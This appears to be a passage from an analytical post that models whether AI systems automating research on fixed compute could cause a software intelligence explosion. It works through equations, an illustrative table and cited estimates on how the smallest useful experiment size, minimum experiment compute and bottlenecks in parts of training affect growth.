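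Ho thinks it would probably be hard to find many large improvements that work at a fixed amount of compute, since otherwise researchers would already have found them. One possible answer, based on directed technical change, is that few people with enough resources were looking. Ho also reports that AI capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 post without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than methods whose value depends on scale. A developer might therefore keep improving its models by building better reinforcement learning environments, though the value of better data may also vary with scale.

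Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying these effects, but he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at roughly 15%. That is near the bottom of Davidson's range of 10% to 40%.

### How fast the extrapolation factor would have to grow

Nobody has measured how *x* changes as software improves, but it is possible to calculate how fast it would have to rise. The calculation starts from Whitfill and Wu's equation for software quality *A*,

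d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*E*, *L*)^λ.

As before, θ is a constant, φ is below 1 if ideas become harder to find, and λ is below 1 if parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. *F* combines the number of near-frontier experiments, *E*, with research labour, *L*. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, *L* grows in proportion to *A*.

Since *E* = *x* · *K*res/*K*tra, and the compute for research (*K*res) and for a frontier run (*K*tra) is fixed, *E* changes only if *x* does. Suppose that *x* rises with software quality according to

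*x* = *x*₀ · *A*^δ.

Here *x*₀ is the extrapolation factor at the start, when *A* is set to 1, and δ measures how quickly *x* rises with software quality. If δ is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in software makes the smallest useful experiment ten times smaller.

*E* now grows as *A*^δ and *L* as *A*. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, the scarcer input limits *F*. In the long run *F* therefore grows as fast as the slower of the two inputs, in proportion to *A*^min(δ, 1). Putting this into the equation gives

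d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(φ + λ · min(δ, 1)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Growth is explosive if the exponent is above 1. The condition for an explosion therefore changes from φ > 1 to

φ + λ · min(δ, 1) > 1.

If δ is 0, this is the original condition. If δ is 1, it is φ + λ > 1, the same condition that applies when labour can easily replace compute. Raising δ above 1 doesn't help further, because labour becomes the scarcer input.

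The table gives an example with φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and σ = 0.5. Experiments and labour both start at 1 and have equal weights, so *F* is 2/(1/*E* + 1/*L*). The last two columns give software's percentage growth rate as a multiple of its starting rate.

| δ | φ + λ · min(δ, 1) | Growth rate when software is 100 times better | Growth rate when software is 10,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
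| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

With δ at 0.5, improvements in extrapolation slow the decline but do not prevent it. With δ at 0.75, growth settles at a steady rate after an initial rise. Only the last row shows an explosion.

When φ is below 1, the condition is the same as *r* · min(δ, 1) > 1, where *r* = λ/(1 − φ) is the returns to research effort. The central historical estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, so δ would have to exceed a threshold between 0.53 and 0.83, depending on *r*. If software efficiency triples each year, *x* would need to grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 a year.

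The trend in Barnett's data, a factor of 1.6 a year, falls a little short and corresponds to a δ of about 0.43. The two rates of pretraining progress give a similar δ, about 0.44, if the compute for a fixed small experiment falls by a factor of 1.5 each year while frontier efficiency rises by a factor of 2.5. This agreement is weak evidence, because neither calculation measures the smallest experiment that would have worked, and both describe human researchers.

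A higher estimate of software progress would not change this comparison much. Ho's best guess is that software efficiency now improves tenfold a year, which would raise *r*. But the same growth in *x* would then correspond to a smaller δ, which would cancel the increase in *r*. The comparison depends on whether *x* grows faster than research effort did in the historical data behind *r*.

### What happens when experiments cannot get any smaller

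If an experiment needs at least *f* FLOP to be useful, the extrapolation factor *x* cannot exceed *K*tra/*f*. Once *x* reaches that limit, the number of experiments stops growing and the original condition, φ > 1, applies again.

Suppose a frontier run uses 10^26 FLOP, *x* starts at 1,000, and *f* is 10^20 FLOP, about 2.5 times the compute for all the experiments in the original Transformer paper. *x* can then rise a thousandfold, to 1 million. In the last row of the table, *x* reaches 1 million when software is 1,000 times better and improving at four times the starting rate. Growth then slows, falling below the starting rate once software is about 24,000 times better.

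If the starting rate were a tripling each year, software would become 1,000 times better in 3.4 years, instead of the 6.3 it would take at a steady rate. Without a minimum size, *A* would become infinite in the equation after about 4.6 years. The minimum makes the acceleration temporary, though its effects could still be enormous.

Better software may also lower *f*. If an experiment has a minimum size because the model must reach a certain ability, *f* falls as training a model to that ability takes less compute. In the best case, *f* falls in proportion to 1/*A*, so the limit on *x* rises as fast as *A* and never stops an explosion. But *f* would fall much less if the experiment must involve thousands of chips, or must last long enough for a slow instability to appear.

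If some questions can only be studied in large experiments, developers may be able to work on others instead. Davidson argues that AI can be improved in several ways, such as better data, software built around a finished model, and extrapolation from small runs. A compute bottleneck would stop an intelligence explosion only if it blocked all of them, so automated researchers could concentrate on whichever needed the least compute.

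Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which progress needs several things to improve together. Suppose training has two necessary parts whose compute adds up, so that overall efficiency *A* satisfies 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂, where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the parts. If both start at 1 and automated researchers can improve only the second, their work can at most double *A*, from 0.5 to 1, however much *A*₂ improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures, where checking takes a lot. If architecture research is one of the necessary parts, progress would be fast at first and then stall until somebody found a way to test architectures with less compute.
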